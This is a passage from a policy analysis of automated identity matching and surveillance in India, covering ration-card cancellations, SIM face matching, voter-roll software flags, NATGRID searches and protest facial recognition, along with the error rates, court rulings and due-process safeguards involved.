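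Matching software usually gives each comparison a score, and somebody sets the threshold above which two records count as the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Setting it means deciding whether the treasury or households will bear most of the mistakes, so a minister should answer for that decision, though an engineer may well make it.

Matching software can be accurate overall even when many of the people on its cancellation list are there by mistake. Suppose a state has a million ration cards, of which 20,000 are fraudulent, and its software catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the genuine ones. It would flag 18,000 fraudulent cards and 9,800 genuine ones. The software would be right about almost 99 per cent of all cards, but more than a third of the families on the list would have done nothing wrong.

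To measure this share, the department can run the software for a few months without cancelling anything and send staff to a random sample of the flagged households. With 400 visits, the result will usually be within five percentage points of the truth. Staff also need to visit some households that the software did not flag, to find out how much fraud it misses. The department should count errors separately for groups likely to fare worse, such as people whose names have several English spellings.

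Even a well-tested system will make mistakes, so notice has to come before a benefit is cancelled. The notice should identify the record that triggered the flag, such as a car's registration number, and allow time for a reply. The benefit should continue until an official has decided. With notice, a family wrongly listed as owning a car loses a morning at a government office. Without it, the family may learn of the cancellation from the shopkeeper, lose months of grain, and have to persuade an office that has already ruled against it that it does not own a car.

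### The fingerprint trial in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how stricter identity checks affect poor households comes from Jharkhand, in eastern India, where the state introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops in random order across administrative blocks. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, compared 87 blocks that received the system early with 45 that received it later. They surveyed just under 4,000 households in a study area with about 15 million beneficiaries. Because the order was random, any later difference between the two groups was probably due to the checks.

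Requiring a fingerprint did not, by itself, reduce theft. The average household received about as much grain as before and spent slightly more time and money collecting it. But nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the trial began, and the value of what they received fell by about 10 per cent. Averaged over all households, the loss was little more than 2 per cent, which officials could easily have mistaken for random variation. The state could have identified in advance most of the households likely to lose out, with one query for ration cards that had no linked number.

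Theft did fall in 2017, when the state began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should have left over and reduced its deliveries by that amount. Shopkeepers who had been selling stock on the side could no longer replace it. Households also received less, presumably because some shopkeepers passed the shortage on to them. The researchers estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reform as a whole.

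*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply in Ideas for India, argues that summaries of the study implied there was experimental evidence that biometric checks had reduced theft, when the study contained none. That is true of the randomised part. The evidence that theft fell comes from comparing deliveries and receipts before and after the state changed how it supplied the shops, and other things may have changed at the same time. The change in supply probably caused the fall, because the timing fits and a shop that receives less grain has less to steal. But that reform depended on accurate stock records, and it is much less clear that it needed everybody's fingerprints.

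The researchers blamed much of the harm on how the state managed the transition, which suggests that a slower one would have hurt fewer people. Almost every ration card in India now has a linked Aadhaar number, so the loss they measured among households without one should be far smaller today, but linking does not help households whose fingerprints fail to scan.

### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

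The southern state of Telangana used matching to decide who should get a ration card. Its system, Samagra Vedika, uses machine learning for entity resolution, which means matching people's records by names and other details, according to Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024). It merges databases to assess applicants and find duplicate or fraudulent beneficiaries. The state police first used it to identify criminals, according to the Pulitzer Center, and the welfare departments have relied on it since 2016.

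The software confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller and the late husband of a woman named Bee, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Software that compares text will rate the two names as close because they differ by only one word. But Syed and Ali are very common names, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two men are the same person. A careful system would have given it little weight without a matching address or date of birth.

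Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software but could agree with it without explanation, so an official with several hundred files to review would usually agree.

The Pulitzer Center reports that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications between 2014 and 2019, all without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these, since the state adopted it for welfare only in 2016. The number of cancelled cards is also uncertain. The Supreme Court of India (2022) referred to 1.9 million, while Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* put the number at 2.1 million (a lakh is 100,000). The article also mentioned 17 parameters that the state had considered.

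The state's High Court had dismissed a challenge to the cancellations because the government had lifted its pandemic lockdown, which had nothing to do with whether the families were eligible. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check every cancelled card in the field and to deal quickly with complaints from cardholders. By July, according to state data published in The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, officials had processed about 206,000 of some 492,000 requests for a fresh check and had found roughly 15,500 (7.5 per cent) of those applicants eligible.

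If the same share of all 1.9 million cancellations was wrong, about 140,000 households lost their food entitlement by mistake. The true number could be lower, because people who knew they were eligible had the most reason to ask for a check. It could also be higher, because some of the poorest families had probably moved, died or given up by then. The state could have estimated the error rate in 2016 by visiting 1,000 households from its list before it cancelled their cards. That would have put the rate between about 6 and 9 per cent, high enough to justify visiting the rest of the households on the list.

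The correction came six years after the state adopted the system and was incomplete. Bee and at least four other women went to the High Court, which found two of the petitioners eligible in November 2023, but those two still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state used the same technology to assess the new applications it invited in January 2024.

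### ASTR and the photographs of phone subscribers

Anyone who buys a SIM card in India gives the phone company a photograph. Fraudsters often get SIM cards in other people's names, so the telecommunications department built a tool called ASTR to find one face behind many connections. ASTR converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. *Government disconnects over 6.4 million fraudulent phone connections through ASTR* describes how the tool looks for faces linked to more than nine SIM cards, the limit per person. The department sends the suspicious phone numbers to the phone companies, which ask the subscribers to verify their identity again and disconnect those who fail.

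The Ministry of Communications' *ASTR* reports that the tool has analysed 1.34 billion connections and flagged more than 6.7 million, of which telecom companies have disconnected 5.9 million after verification. By February 2026, the number disconnected had risen to more than 8.8 million, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). An earlier answer to Parliament, reported in Rediff's *Telcos Disconnect 73 Lakh Mobile Connections*, gave figures of 8.1 million flagged and 7.3 million disconnected in August 2024, apparently for the same programme.

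About 88 per cent of the connections that ASTR flagged (5.9 million of 6.7 million) failed a later check, but this is not the tool's accuracy, because a subscriber can fail for reasons unrelated to fraud. A migrant worker may have had his phone switched off, someone else may have ignored the message because it looked like a scam, and a father may have bought SIM cards for the whole family with his own photograph. The other 800,000 or so connections either passed or were still awaiting a check. Some of them were probably false alarms, but the official figures do not separate the two groups or show how many fraudulent connections ASTR missed. The ministry promises "High Precision and High recall" but gives no number for either. These are the right things to measure. Precision is the share of flagged connections that are really fraudulent, and recall is the share of all fraudulent connections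 that the tool finds. Calling a random sample of disconnected subscribers would give an estimate of precision within a few weeks.

The number of comparisons creates a separate difficulty. Among n photographs there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1.34 billion photographs form about 9 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Software that wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a trillion would still produce about 900,000 false matches.

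The ministry has not published enough to establish whether ASTR compares every pair of photographs. It calls the tool a pan-India analysis and describes a "self-similarity" search, which means comparing a database with itself. Comparing every pair would take about 28 years on a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second, or about ten days on a thousand such machines, so it is possible but wasteful. Most large systems first sort the vectors into groups and then compare each photograph only with its closest neighbours. This saves a lot of computing but removes few false matches, because it skips pairs that look nothing alike and still compares strangers who look similar.

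The nine-card limit is a better protection. A single chance resemblance would not push an honest subscriber over it, and at one false match in a trillion, hardly anyone would match nine strangers by accident. However, face-matching errors are not spread evenly. Blurred photographs tend to resemble other blurred photographs, and faces partly hidden by a scarf or turban give the software less to compare. If one poor photograph matches two people, software that groups similar faces may merge their connections into one cluster. The ministry says the tool copes with turbans and burqas, and an outside tester should check that claim.

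ASTR has an important advantage over Samagra Vedika because subscribers can respond before losing service. Losing a number can also lock its owner out of UPI payments and any account that sends one-time passwords by text message, so subscribers need a fair chance to respond. To reduce the harm, a department could start with faces that appear on hundreds of connections, where innocent explanations are rare, and require an attempt to phone the subscriber before disconnecting anyone closer to the limit on connections. The ministry also offers ASTR to the police for finding suspects, which raises different problems.

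### Voters flagged by software

In June 2025 the Election Commission announced a Special Intensive Revision (SIR) of the electoral rolls, a re-registration of voters that began in Bihar. In the second phase, which covered 12 states, people could stay on the roll without showing documents if they or a relative appeared on a voter list from about twenty years earlier. Shortly before the draft rolls were due, the Commission activated software that checked these family links and marked doubtful ones as "logical discrepancies".

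The Reporters' Collective's *ECI's software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects* (a crore is ten million) set out the rules. The software flagged a voter if:

- more than six people had linked themselves to the same ancestor;
- the voter's parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- the relative's name did not match the old list; or
- the voter's gender did not seem to fit the name.

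If a woman has a daughter at 19 and that daughter has a son at 19, the grandmother is 38 years older than her grandson, so the third of these rules would flag him. The name rule depended on computers reading scans of old paper lists. A senior election official told the Collective that nobody knew whether the results were 95 per cent accurate or 60 per cent. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, about 3.8 million genuine voters in West Bengal would have failed the check if each relied on one old entry.

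By mid-December the software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, 17 per cent of the total, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, 41 per cent. Software that marks two-fifths of a state's voters as suspicious is almost certainly unreliable. The Election Commission had already abandoned software for finding duplicate voters in Bihar after many of the suspected duplicates turned out to be different people. But it published no test of the new software, and its local officials had no written instructions on what proof would clear a voter.

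When the Supreme Court intervened in West Bengal on 19 January 2026, officials had already sent notices to about 14 million people, 13.6 million of them over logical discrepancies, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026). The judges ordered officials to display the names in village and ward offices, give people ten more days to respond, allow representatives to act for them, hold hearings and issue receipts. These instructions about notice were sensible, and a department could copy them for ration cards, but none of them required the Election Commission to test the software or correct its rules.

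In a second order, on 20 February, the judges described a "trust deficit" between the state government and the Commission, and asked the Calcutta High Court to lend judicial officers to decide the remaining cases. About 8 million cases still needed checking, which would have taken the available officers nearly 80 days, so the court suggested borrowing more officers from two nearby states, as Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* reported.

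The officers eventually found 2,716,393 people ineligible, according to the Commission's count, cited in The Wire's *West Bengal SIR tribunals were meant for voter restoration*. Devdiscourse's *Bengal SIR* reports that they examined the cases of more than 6 million voters, so they rejected about 45 per cent at most. Roy (2026), in *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*, reports that the Commission cited a rejection rate of 47 per cent to the Supreme Court in April, in reply to criticism of the exercise. That rate is a strong argument for the exercise if the alternative was to check nobody, but it also means that more than half of the people who had to defend their right to vote before a judicial officer turned out to be entitled to it.

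### Appeals that came too late

The Supreme Court ordered the creation of appeal tribunals on 10 March, but ruled in April that people with pending appeals could not vote in the state election on 23 and 29 April, according to International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026). The tribunals cleared 1,607 voters in time.

By 7 August they had decided 82,782 of about 3.8 million appeals. Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* worked out from an official reply that the voter was on the roll after 75,443 of those decisions, or 91 per cent. This figure mixes two kinds of case, so it doesn't measure how often the judicial officers were wrong. Some appeals came from removed voters, and others from the Commission or private objectors trying to remove someone else. A voter who survived such an objection also counts as included.

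The split between these two kinds of appeal is disputed. The Commission's September affidavit did not give it, according to Jain (2026) in *West Bengal SIR*. In August a lawyer told the Supreme Court that removed voters had filed about 700,000 appeals, and The Wire concluded that three-quarters of removed voters had never appealed. By 23 November the figure given in court was 2.2 million, Roy reported in *West Bengal SIR*. If that is correct, about four-fifths of the removed voters did appeal, so most people managed the procedure but the tribunals could not keep up. At their early pace of 552 decisions a day, the tribunals would need about eleven years to decide all the appeals.

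The judges responded on 23 November by putting removed voters' appeals first, deferring the others and ordering more tribunals. The order is a clear improvement, but it came seven months after the election.

The errors may also have affected some groups more than others. The Wire classified the surnames on the Commission's deletion lists and estimated that 70 per cent belonged to Muslims, who make up about 24 per cent of the state's electorate. Surnames are an imperfect guide to religion, but misclassification alone could hardly produce so large a gap. Software can produce one without any data on religion, for instance if Muslim names have more spellings in English or if larger families trigger the six-person rule. The lists do not separate the software's effect from that of the officials who reviewed its results, so a test before deployment should count errors by group.

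In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision in Bihar as proportionate, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise*. Deccan Chronicle's *SIR Is Must For Fair Polls, SC Backs EC* quotes the judges' reasoning that appropriate safeguards can make lawful a process that at first looks exclusionary. That reasoning holds only if the safeguards work before people lose something, and in West Bengal the appeal worked in time for 1,607 voters.

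### From the voter list to the ration shop

On 4 June 2026 West Bengal's food department linked ration entitlements to the categories produced by the voter revision, such as dead, shifted and deleted. Roy's *Plea claims people not getting rations after West Bengal SIR exclusion* reports a farm workers' union's estimate that between 3.5 and 6 million ration cards could become inactive if officials applied the link mechanically. The union argued that the state was using data collected to revise the electoral roll for a completely different purpose, which is a clear breach of purpose limitation. The objection on accuracy is just as strong, because a woman whose age is wrong in a scanned list could lose first her vote and then her rice, although the electoral software did not measure whether she was poor.

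The courts responded slowly and piecemeal. The Supreme Court sent the union to the Calcutta High Court, which on 1 July refused to suspend the policy because no affected person had objected (Das, 2026, *Denial Of Ration Benefits Due To SIR Deletion*). Four weeks later the same court protected the rations of one man who did object (Das, 2026, *Can Deletion From Electoral Roll Justify Denial Of Ration?*). On 25 August the Supreme Court said orally that removal from the electoral roll does not by itself end a person's other benefits (Jain, 2026, *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss*).

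Meanwhile, the state decided to keep paying people who had appealed against their removal, at least until the tribunals ruled. A senior official said that those who had not appealed would receive nothing under any government scheme. Access to food therefore depended on meeting a 15-day deadline for an electoral appeal. On 23 November a petitioner was still asking the Supreme Court for a one-line clarification that removal does not end welfare (Jain, 2026, *Petitioner Urges Supreme Court To Clarify SIR Deletion Won't Lead To Denial*).

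### The case for matching

Officials are right that matching finds real fraud. ASTR found people who had obtained thousands of phone connections, which no clerk checking application forms would have noticed. Voter lists do accumulate entries for people who have died, moved or registered twice. In Telangana, officials who re-examined cancelled ration cards upheld the cancellation in more than 90 per cent of the cases they had processed by July 2022. Some of those households may have become ineligible after receiving a card, without cheating anyone, but the state had no duty to keep supplying them.

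These successes justify using software to decide whom to check, but they do not show that the state had to cancel first and check afterwards. Telangana eventually had to do the field visits anyway, under a court order and after years of missed rations. If it had visited the households on its list before cancelling their cards, it would have saved nearly as much grain, since ineligible families would have lost their cards a few months later, and most eligible families would have kept theirs. Delay can also do harm, particularly with SIM cards, because a fraudster can rob many people in a week. A phone company might therefore reasonably suspend a number at once when the same face appears on 500 connections. Leaving a doubtful ration card active costs the state only a few kilograms of cheap grain a month per person, so it can wait until it has checked.

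### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

A Dutch court accepted the case for fighting fraud but still stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication). The system let government agencies pool records on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing, and used a risk model to pick out people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. A flag led to an investigation but did not itself cancel anything, so SyRI was milder than Samagra Vedika.

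The District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check them, and it did not automatically tell people that the system had processed their data. The judges were also concerned that SyRI might discriminate, because the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

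In the case that civil society groups brought against SyRI, the government had to show that outsiders could verify the system, and it failed. The groups did not have to produce anyone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. In India, the Supreme Court in 2018 expected petitioners to name a less intrusive alternative to Aadhaar, and the Calcutta High Court waited for someone who had gone hungry to come forward. Secrecy counts against the government under the Dutch approach but protects a system under the Indian one, because people who do not know why they lost a benefit can seldom prove that software was to blame. The court in The Hague would probably not accept the ministry's unquantified claims for ASTR or the Election Commission's undocumented software.

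The Dutch government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

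## Limiting police and intelligence searches

Most people whose records a police officer searches never find out, so they can't challenge the search in court, whereas a family that loses its rations because of a software match finds out at the shop and can complain. Rules on police searches therefore have to work without complaints from the people they protect.

Rules on police and intelligence searches need to set out which agencies may search, for which offences, who must approve a search, what the system records about it, and whether the person is told. India has settled these questions separately for each database. It tightly restricts access to the fingerprints in the Aadhaar repository, but sets much looser limits on the network through which police and intelligence agencies can query almost everything else.

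### The fingerprints that police cannot search

The rule on fingerprints comes from the case of a seven-year-old girl who was raped at her school in Goa in 2013. The Central Bureau of Investigation, the federal police agency, could not identify fingerprints from the scene, so it asked for UIDAI's biometric records of the state's residents. A local court agreed, and the Bombay High Court then ordered experts to examine whether the Aadhaar database could be used to match the prints. UIDAI appealed. On 24 March 2014 the Supreme Court suspended the High Court's order and barred UIDAI from giving any enrolled person's biometrics to any agency without that person's written consent.

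People in Goa had given their fingerprints to get an identity number. The search would have treated every one of them as a possible rapist, and if it had succeeded, every police force in India would have made similar requests. But the order blocking the search also gave up a chance of finding the attacker, who may well have enrolled.

Section 29 of the Aadhaar Act turned the order into a permanent ban on sharing fingerprints and iris scans, even with the person's consent. In 2022 Delhi Police asked the Delhi High Court to have UIDAI compare crime-scene prints and a suspect's photograph with its database in a murder case. UIDAI opposed the request, citing the ban.

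Section 33 governs the rest of what UIDAI holds, including names, addresses, face photographs and six months of authentication records. Under the original 2016 Act, a district judge could order UIDAI to disclose these after hearing from UIDAI alone. The Supreme Court's 2018 judgment added a hearing for the person concerned and a right to challenge the order in a higher court. In 2019, Parliament wrote the hearing into the Act and allowed only High Court judges to make the order.

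This is the strictest search rule in India, and it is awkward for the police when they are looking for a fugitive, because a hearing before the search would warn him. A better rule might let the judge postpone the hearing when a warning would defeat the search, and then require it within a fixed time.

The Act also allows disclosure for national security. Originally, an officer of Joint Secretary rank, a senior but not top civil service grade, could direct UIDAI to disclose information. A committee of three officials reviewed each direction before it took effect. The Supreme Court struck this provision down in 2018. It accepted that national security can justify disclosure, but said that a more senior officer should decide and that a judge, preferably a sitting High Court judge, should be involved. The 2019 amendment raised the required rank to Secretary, the highest grade in a ministry,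 but did not add a judge. The reviewing committee still consists of civil servants, one of whom heads the ministry that UIDAI belongs to.

As worded, this route lifts the ban on using fingerprints for other purposes but not the ban on sharing them, so the government could also argue that UIDAI may run a search on its own computers and hand over only a name. A judge on the committee would be the obvious person to test that argument.

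Section 33 protects only the data UIDAI holds. Police need an order from a High Court judge to get UIDAI's list of Yes and No answers. A state food department's ration log shows where a family shops, but police can probably get it under their ordinary power to demand documents, which requires only a written order from the officer in charge of a police station.

### NATGRID

The National Intelligence Grid, or NATGRID, lets police and intelligence agencies query many government and private databases from one place. The home ministry planned it after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Functioning of NATGRID* (2012), the government called it the first project of its kind in March 2012, when an MP asked whether it would link databases to fight terrorism and what the government was doing about privacy. No Act of Parliament sets out what NATGRID may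 do. In 2011 the government exempted it from the Right to Information Act, except for questions about corruption or human rights violations.

The Hindu reported in December 2025 that NATGRID was handling about 45,000 requests a month. Vision IAS's *Govt. links intel grid to National Population Register* (2025), a training company's digest of that report, says the system became operational in 2024. At first only ten central agencies could use it, including the Intelligence Bureau and the foreign intelligence service. Police officers ranked Superintendent (typically the head of a district's force) or higher can now use it too, and the ministry has urged states to use it extensively for data such as driving licences, airline records and Aadhaar. It isn't clear whether "Aadhaar" here means UIDAI's own records or Aadhaar numbers that other departments have added to their files. Each disclosure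 of UIDAI's records has to go through Section 33, which may not apply to the other departments' files.

The majority in the 2018 Aadhaar case was reassured by a legal ban on merging separate databases. NATGRID leaves each record where it is but searches several databases at once, which gives an officer much the same result as merging them.

| | Court order for Aadhaar data | National security direction for Aadhaar data | NATGRID query |
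|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any agency that persuades the court | The agency named in the direction | Central agencies, and police from Superintendent upwards |
| Grounds | Any that the judge accepts | National security | Intelligence and criminal investigation, with no statutory list of offences |
| Who approves | A High Court judge | A Secretary, with review by three other officials | Internal rules decide |
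| What is recorded | A court file | A written direction, valid for three months | A log entry for each query |
| Does the person find out? | Yes, before disclosure | The Act does not require it | No statute requires it |

The same digest says that the government has linked NATGRID to the National Population Register, which lists about 1.19 billion residents family by family. The register's statute concerns citizenship. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2014) told parliament that it had created the register under the Citizenship Act and the 2003 rules on national identity cards, that enrolment was a legal obligation, and that it had collected details of 1.18 billion people in 2010. The people who answered the census-takers' questions about their households had no reason to think that police would use the answers to find a suspect's relatives. This use plainly breaches purpose limitation. The register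 is also a poor source for finding relatives, because officials last updated it in 2015. Children born since then are missing, and many families have moved.

### What one photograph can return

NATGRID's analytical tool, Gandiva, combines face matching with entity resolution, the technique Telangana used on ration cards. Adda247's *NATGRID to be Integrated with NPR for Strengthened Criminal Investigation Framework* lists the sources of the photographs Gandiva searches as phone companies' identity checks, driving licences, vehicle registrations and other photo-based identity systems. Adda247 is an exam-preparation site, so the list may not be exact. These are the largest collections of labelled faces in India outside Aadhaar.

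Suppose a bag explodes at a bus station, and a shop camera shows a man leaving it there. A search might go like this:

1. An officer uploads the picture, and Gandiva returns the ten most similar faces, with names.
2. Entity resolution gathers the other records that seem to belong to each of the ten, such as phone numbers, vehicles and flights.
3. The population register adds their households. At five people each, the officer now has the details of 50 people.
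4. NATGRID is due to connect to a database covering about 14,000 police stations, which would show whether any of the 50 has a police record.
5. For the most promising names, the officer asks for bank statements, which NATGRID classes as highly sensitive.

At most one of the ten men is the man in the picture. The other nine, and their families, are in the file because of a resemblance. If the bomber has never had a phone or licence in his own name, all 50 people are in the file for that reason. Each match can also pull in the wrong records, as happened when the software confused the rickshaw puller in Telangana with a car owner. A man whom Gandiva confuses with a suspect may be questioned or arrested, and his lawyer may never learn that the lead came from software.

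A good design would require the officer to justify each step. The first search could return ten faces without names, and a trained examiner could discard the obvious mistakes before the system reveals any identities. Viewing household details could require a written reason for each person, and viewing bank statements could require a judge's approval. In the example, this would probably reduce the number of people exposed from 50 to about ten, and it might add an hour to an investigation that will take weeks. If an attack were still in progress, the officer could go ahead and justify each step the next day.

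Gandiva can also search without a suspect. Organiser's *NATGRID* (2026), an enthusiastic account in a Hindu nationalist weekly, explains that the tool correlates internet logs, phone metadata, sudden increases in travel and financial irregularities into a "risk pattern", and can show connections that no investigator has asked about. This is a much bigger step than speeding up queries, because approval rules assume that an officer names a person and gives a reason, whereas here the software supplies the name. If a pattern fits one resident in 100,000, it will fit about 11,900 people in the register, nearly all of them innocent, since very few people are planning an attack. India should not allow this kind of search without a statute that specifies which patterns officials may look for, who tests those patterns and what may happen to people the software flags.

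### Facial recognition at Jantar Mantar

In June 2026 students began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's designated protest site, over a leak of the exam paper for India's medical colleges. A group called the Cockroach Janta Party led the protest, which had police permission. On 20 July the protesters marched on Parliament. The day ended in violence, and each side blames the other for it.

A. A. Rahim, an opposition MP, gave the most detailed account of the surveillance when he challenged it in the Supreme Court. In *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, Rahim (2026) alleged that the police filmed the crowd with fixed cameras, drones, body cameras and officers' own phones. According to the petition, software compared the faces with an undisclosed database, both in a surveillance vehicle called Ikshana and through smart glasses called AjnaLens. Officers also allegedly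 took fingerprints from people at random, without arresting them, and used a mobile app to check them against the national criminal fingerprint system. Nobody put up signs about the surveillance, and some protesters said that officers threatened to send their photographs to their parents and colleges.

These are one side's claims, but the police had confirmed part of them, telling reporters they had put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits and linked them to their database. The petition also cites a press report in which a senior officer said the police were following no rules on how long to keep data from the protests.

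#### How the police answered

The police position changed during the case. Srivastava's *Ensuring law and order, not snooping* reports that on 20 July the police denied any intrusive surveillance in a Delhi High Court case brought by Aishe Ghosh. Four days later, according to Jha's *Right to privacy claims at protest site ironic*, the central government told the same court that filming protests was routine and that it was ironic to claim privacy at a place like Jantar Mantar.

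By 18 August the police had given the Supreme Court a fuller answer in an affidavit, which Roy describes in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said that the system identified only people with criminal records, 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July, and did not build profiles of everyone present. The police had denied intrusive surveillance on 20 July, the first day of that count. They may have meant that facial recognition is not intrusive, but a judge hearing the denial could easily have concluded that they were only filming.

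The affidavit's main claim cannot be right about what the cameras do, because software can only find a listed person in a crowd by measuring the face of everyone who passes and comparing it with the list. The police may discard the measurements of people who do not match, which would be an important protection, but nobody outside the force has checked whether they do.

Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, told the court that the system finds only "hardened criminals", people accused of serious offences, and that officers investigate in the field before acting on a match (Live Law, 2026). The protest reportedly drew more than 10,000 people at its peak. If only 10,000 different people had passed the cameras that week, the 2,873 people matched would mean that nearly 29 per cent were accused of serious crimes, which is hard to believe of a student protest. Far more people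 probably passed the cameras, but the database may also be broader than Mehta suggested, or some of the matches may be wrong. Only 92 of the 2,873 people, about 3 per cent, were linked to more than ten cases.

In 2022 Delhi Police said they treated a similarity score of 80 per cent or more as a match, according to a reply Rahim attached to the petition. A score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the two faces belong to the same person. How often this threshold produces a wrong match depends on the software, the picture and the size of the list. The police could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many of the 2,873 matches officers confirmed in person. They should also say what happened to those people, because someone with a pending criminal case still has the right to protest.

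Another doubt concerns people without records. On 3 August a lawyer for the protesters told the Supreme Court that only facial recognition could explain how the government had identified everyone there. Mehta replied that "it was not just facial recognition but social media and other things too", according to Live Law (2026). His reply fits poorly with the affidavit of two weeks later, although a quick answer in court is weaker evidence than a sworn statement. Live Law also reported that another lawyer had alleged on 28 July that the police had combined the face matches with Aadhaar data and that protesters were receiving messages telling them to come and explain themselves. If officers had used UIDAI's records without a court order or a national security direction, they would have broken the Aadhaar Act. The messages do not prove that they used those records, because phone companies' subscriber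 records would be a much easier source of names and numbers.

#### Whether any law allowed it

The strongest defence of protest surveillance is that a protest is public and an officer may look at anyone there. *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, quotes Ghosh's lawyer, Nandita Rao, replying that the 2017 privacy judgment protects people in public places "even during a protest". Rao is right about the principle, since the judgment's main opinion says that people do not give up their privacy by going out in public, but how far the protection extends is less settled. An officer at a barrier might recognise a few dozen faces, while software can check every face against millions and keep a list of who attended. That would discourage many people from going, including people of no interest to the police.

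The proportionality test first requires a law that authorises the measure. Rahim argues that police standing orders on protests are not laws and, in any case, do not mention facial recognition. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022, lets police take fingerprints, photographs and other measurements from arrested people and convicts, among others, and lets a magistrate order anyone to give them for an investigation. The Act gives police a legal basis for holding a database of suspects, but it doesn't obviously allow them to scan a crowd to identify people.

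On necessity, the petition points to barricades, entry checks and a large police presence, which could have stopped a violent person without identifying anyone else. The police could reply that a guard at a gate does not know who is violent. That reply would more easily justify searching for a short list of people wanted for specific offences than for everyone with a serious case on file.

#### Where the cases stand

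On 28 July the Delhi High Court suggested that Ghosh study the police's procedures and the DPDP Act, then file a new petition (Prasad 2026, *Jantar Mantar Protests*). The same day the Supreme Court barred coercive action against the students and the publication of their personal digital data (Jain 2026, *Supreme Court To Order SIT Probe Into Student Protest Violence*). The Supreme Court's order did not stop the police from searching the data they had collected.

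The Supreme Court agreed on 13 August to hear Rahim's petition and grouped it with earlier ones (The Pioneer, *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar*, 2026). CarbonCopy's *SC to Examine Delhi Police's Use of Facial Recognition Tech During Protests* (2026) reports that these included one from Ghosh. Five days later the judges decided to set up a committee to establish the facts about the violence, and said they would consider the legal questions about facial recognition after it reported (The Pioneer, *SC orders probe into July 20 violence*, 2026). On 3 November they asked for responses to a further petition about facial surveillance at protest sites. Jain's *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* (2026) reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what reasonable expectation of privacy people have in a public place. The court had not ruled on whether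 the July searches were lawful.

Nair reports in *Supreme Court Sets Up 5 Member Panel To Probe Police Excesses* that the court ordered the police to preserve footage from fixed cameras, drones and body cameras as evidence for the committee. People alleging police violence need this footage, but preserving it also keeps thousands of protesters' faces on police systems. The court could resolve this by having its registry hold a sealed copy and ordering the police to keep their own copy away from facial recognition software.

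The police have not waited for a ruling. In October, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reported that they were planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras. As with Aadhaar enrolment, each purchase made before the judgment will give the government another reason to ask the court to leave the system in place.

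Rahim also asked the court to stop the two companies that supplied the vehicle and the glasses from using protesters' images to train or test their products. This request should be easy to grant whatever the court decides about the police, because a company isn't keeping public order when it uses those images to improve its software.

### What the privacy law exempts

The DPDP Act will do little to limit these searches when its main duties begin in May 2027, because several exemptions in Section 17 cover the police and other state bodies.

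Any organisation that processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence is exempt from most of the Act, including the rules on notice and consent and people's rights to see, correct and erase their data. It must still keep the data secure and remains responsible for its contractors. A police force would qualify for this exemption without applying.

The central government can also exempt a state agency from the whole Act, including its security duties, by naming the agency in a notification. The permitted grounds include the security of the state and public order, the reason Delhi Police gave for the cameras at Jantar Mantar. The exemption also covers data that such an agency passes to the central government. State bodies generally do not have to erase data once they have finished with it.

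A government committee's 2018 draft of the privacy law exempted processing for state security only if a law authorised it and it was necessary and proportionate. The version Parliament passed has none of these conditions, and petitioners have challenged its exemption, Section 17, in the Supreme Court.

Section 17 removes duties that the Act would otherwise impose, but it does not authorize searches. An agency still needs legal authority to search and must satisfy the constitutional proportionality test. Officials may well treat an exemption from the Act as approval to search, so a police lawyer should ask which statute allows the search before asking which exemption applies.

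### The case for fast searches

There is a serious argument for NATGRID. David Headley, who scouted targets for the Mumbai attackers, travelled to India several times before the attack, leaving records scattered among visa offices, airlines and hotels. Investigators who have to write to each of them may wait days or weeks for answers. That delay can be deadly if an attacker is still at large or a kidnapper is driving a child across state lines. Without a single system, some requests would also be made informally, such as by an officer telephoning a friend at a phone company, which leaves a poorer record.

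Faster searches help most when investigators already have a name, a number or a face. Before the attacks, nobody in India was looking for Headley, so faster searches would not have helped unless something had prompted one. Gandiva's pattern searches are the hardest to justify, though supporters might argue that they are meant for finding people nobody is looking for yet. The reported 45,000 requests a month show how much the system is used, but not how often it succeeds. Parliament would learn much more from knowing how many requests led to a charge, how many concerned terrorism and how many concerned ordinary crime.

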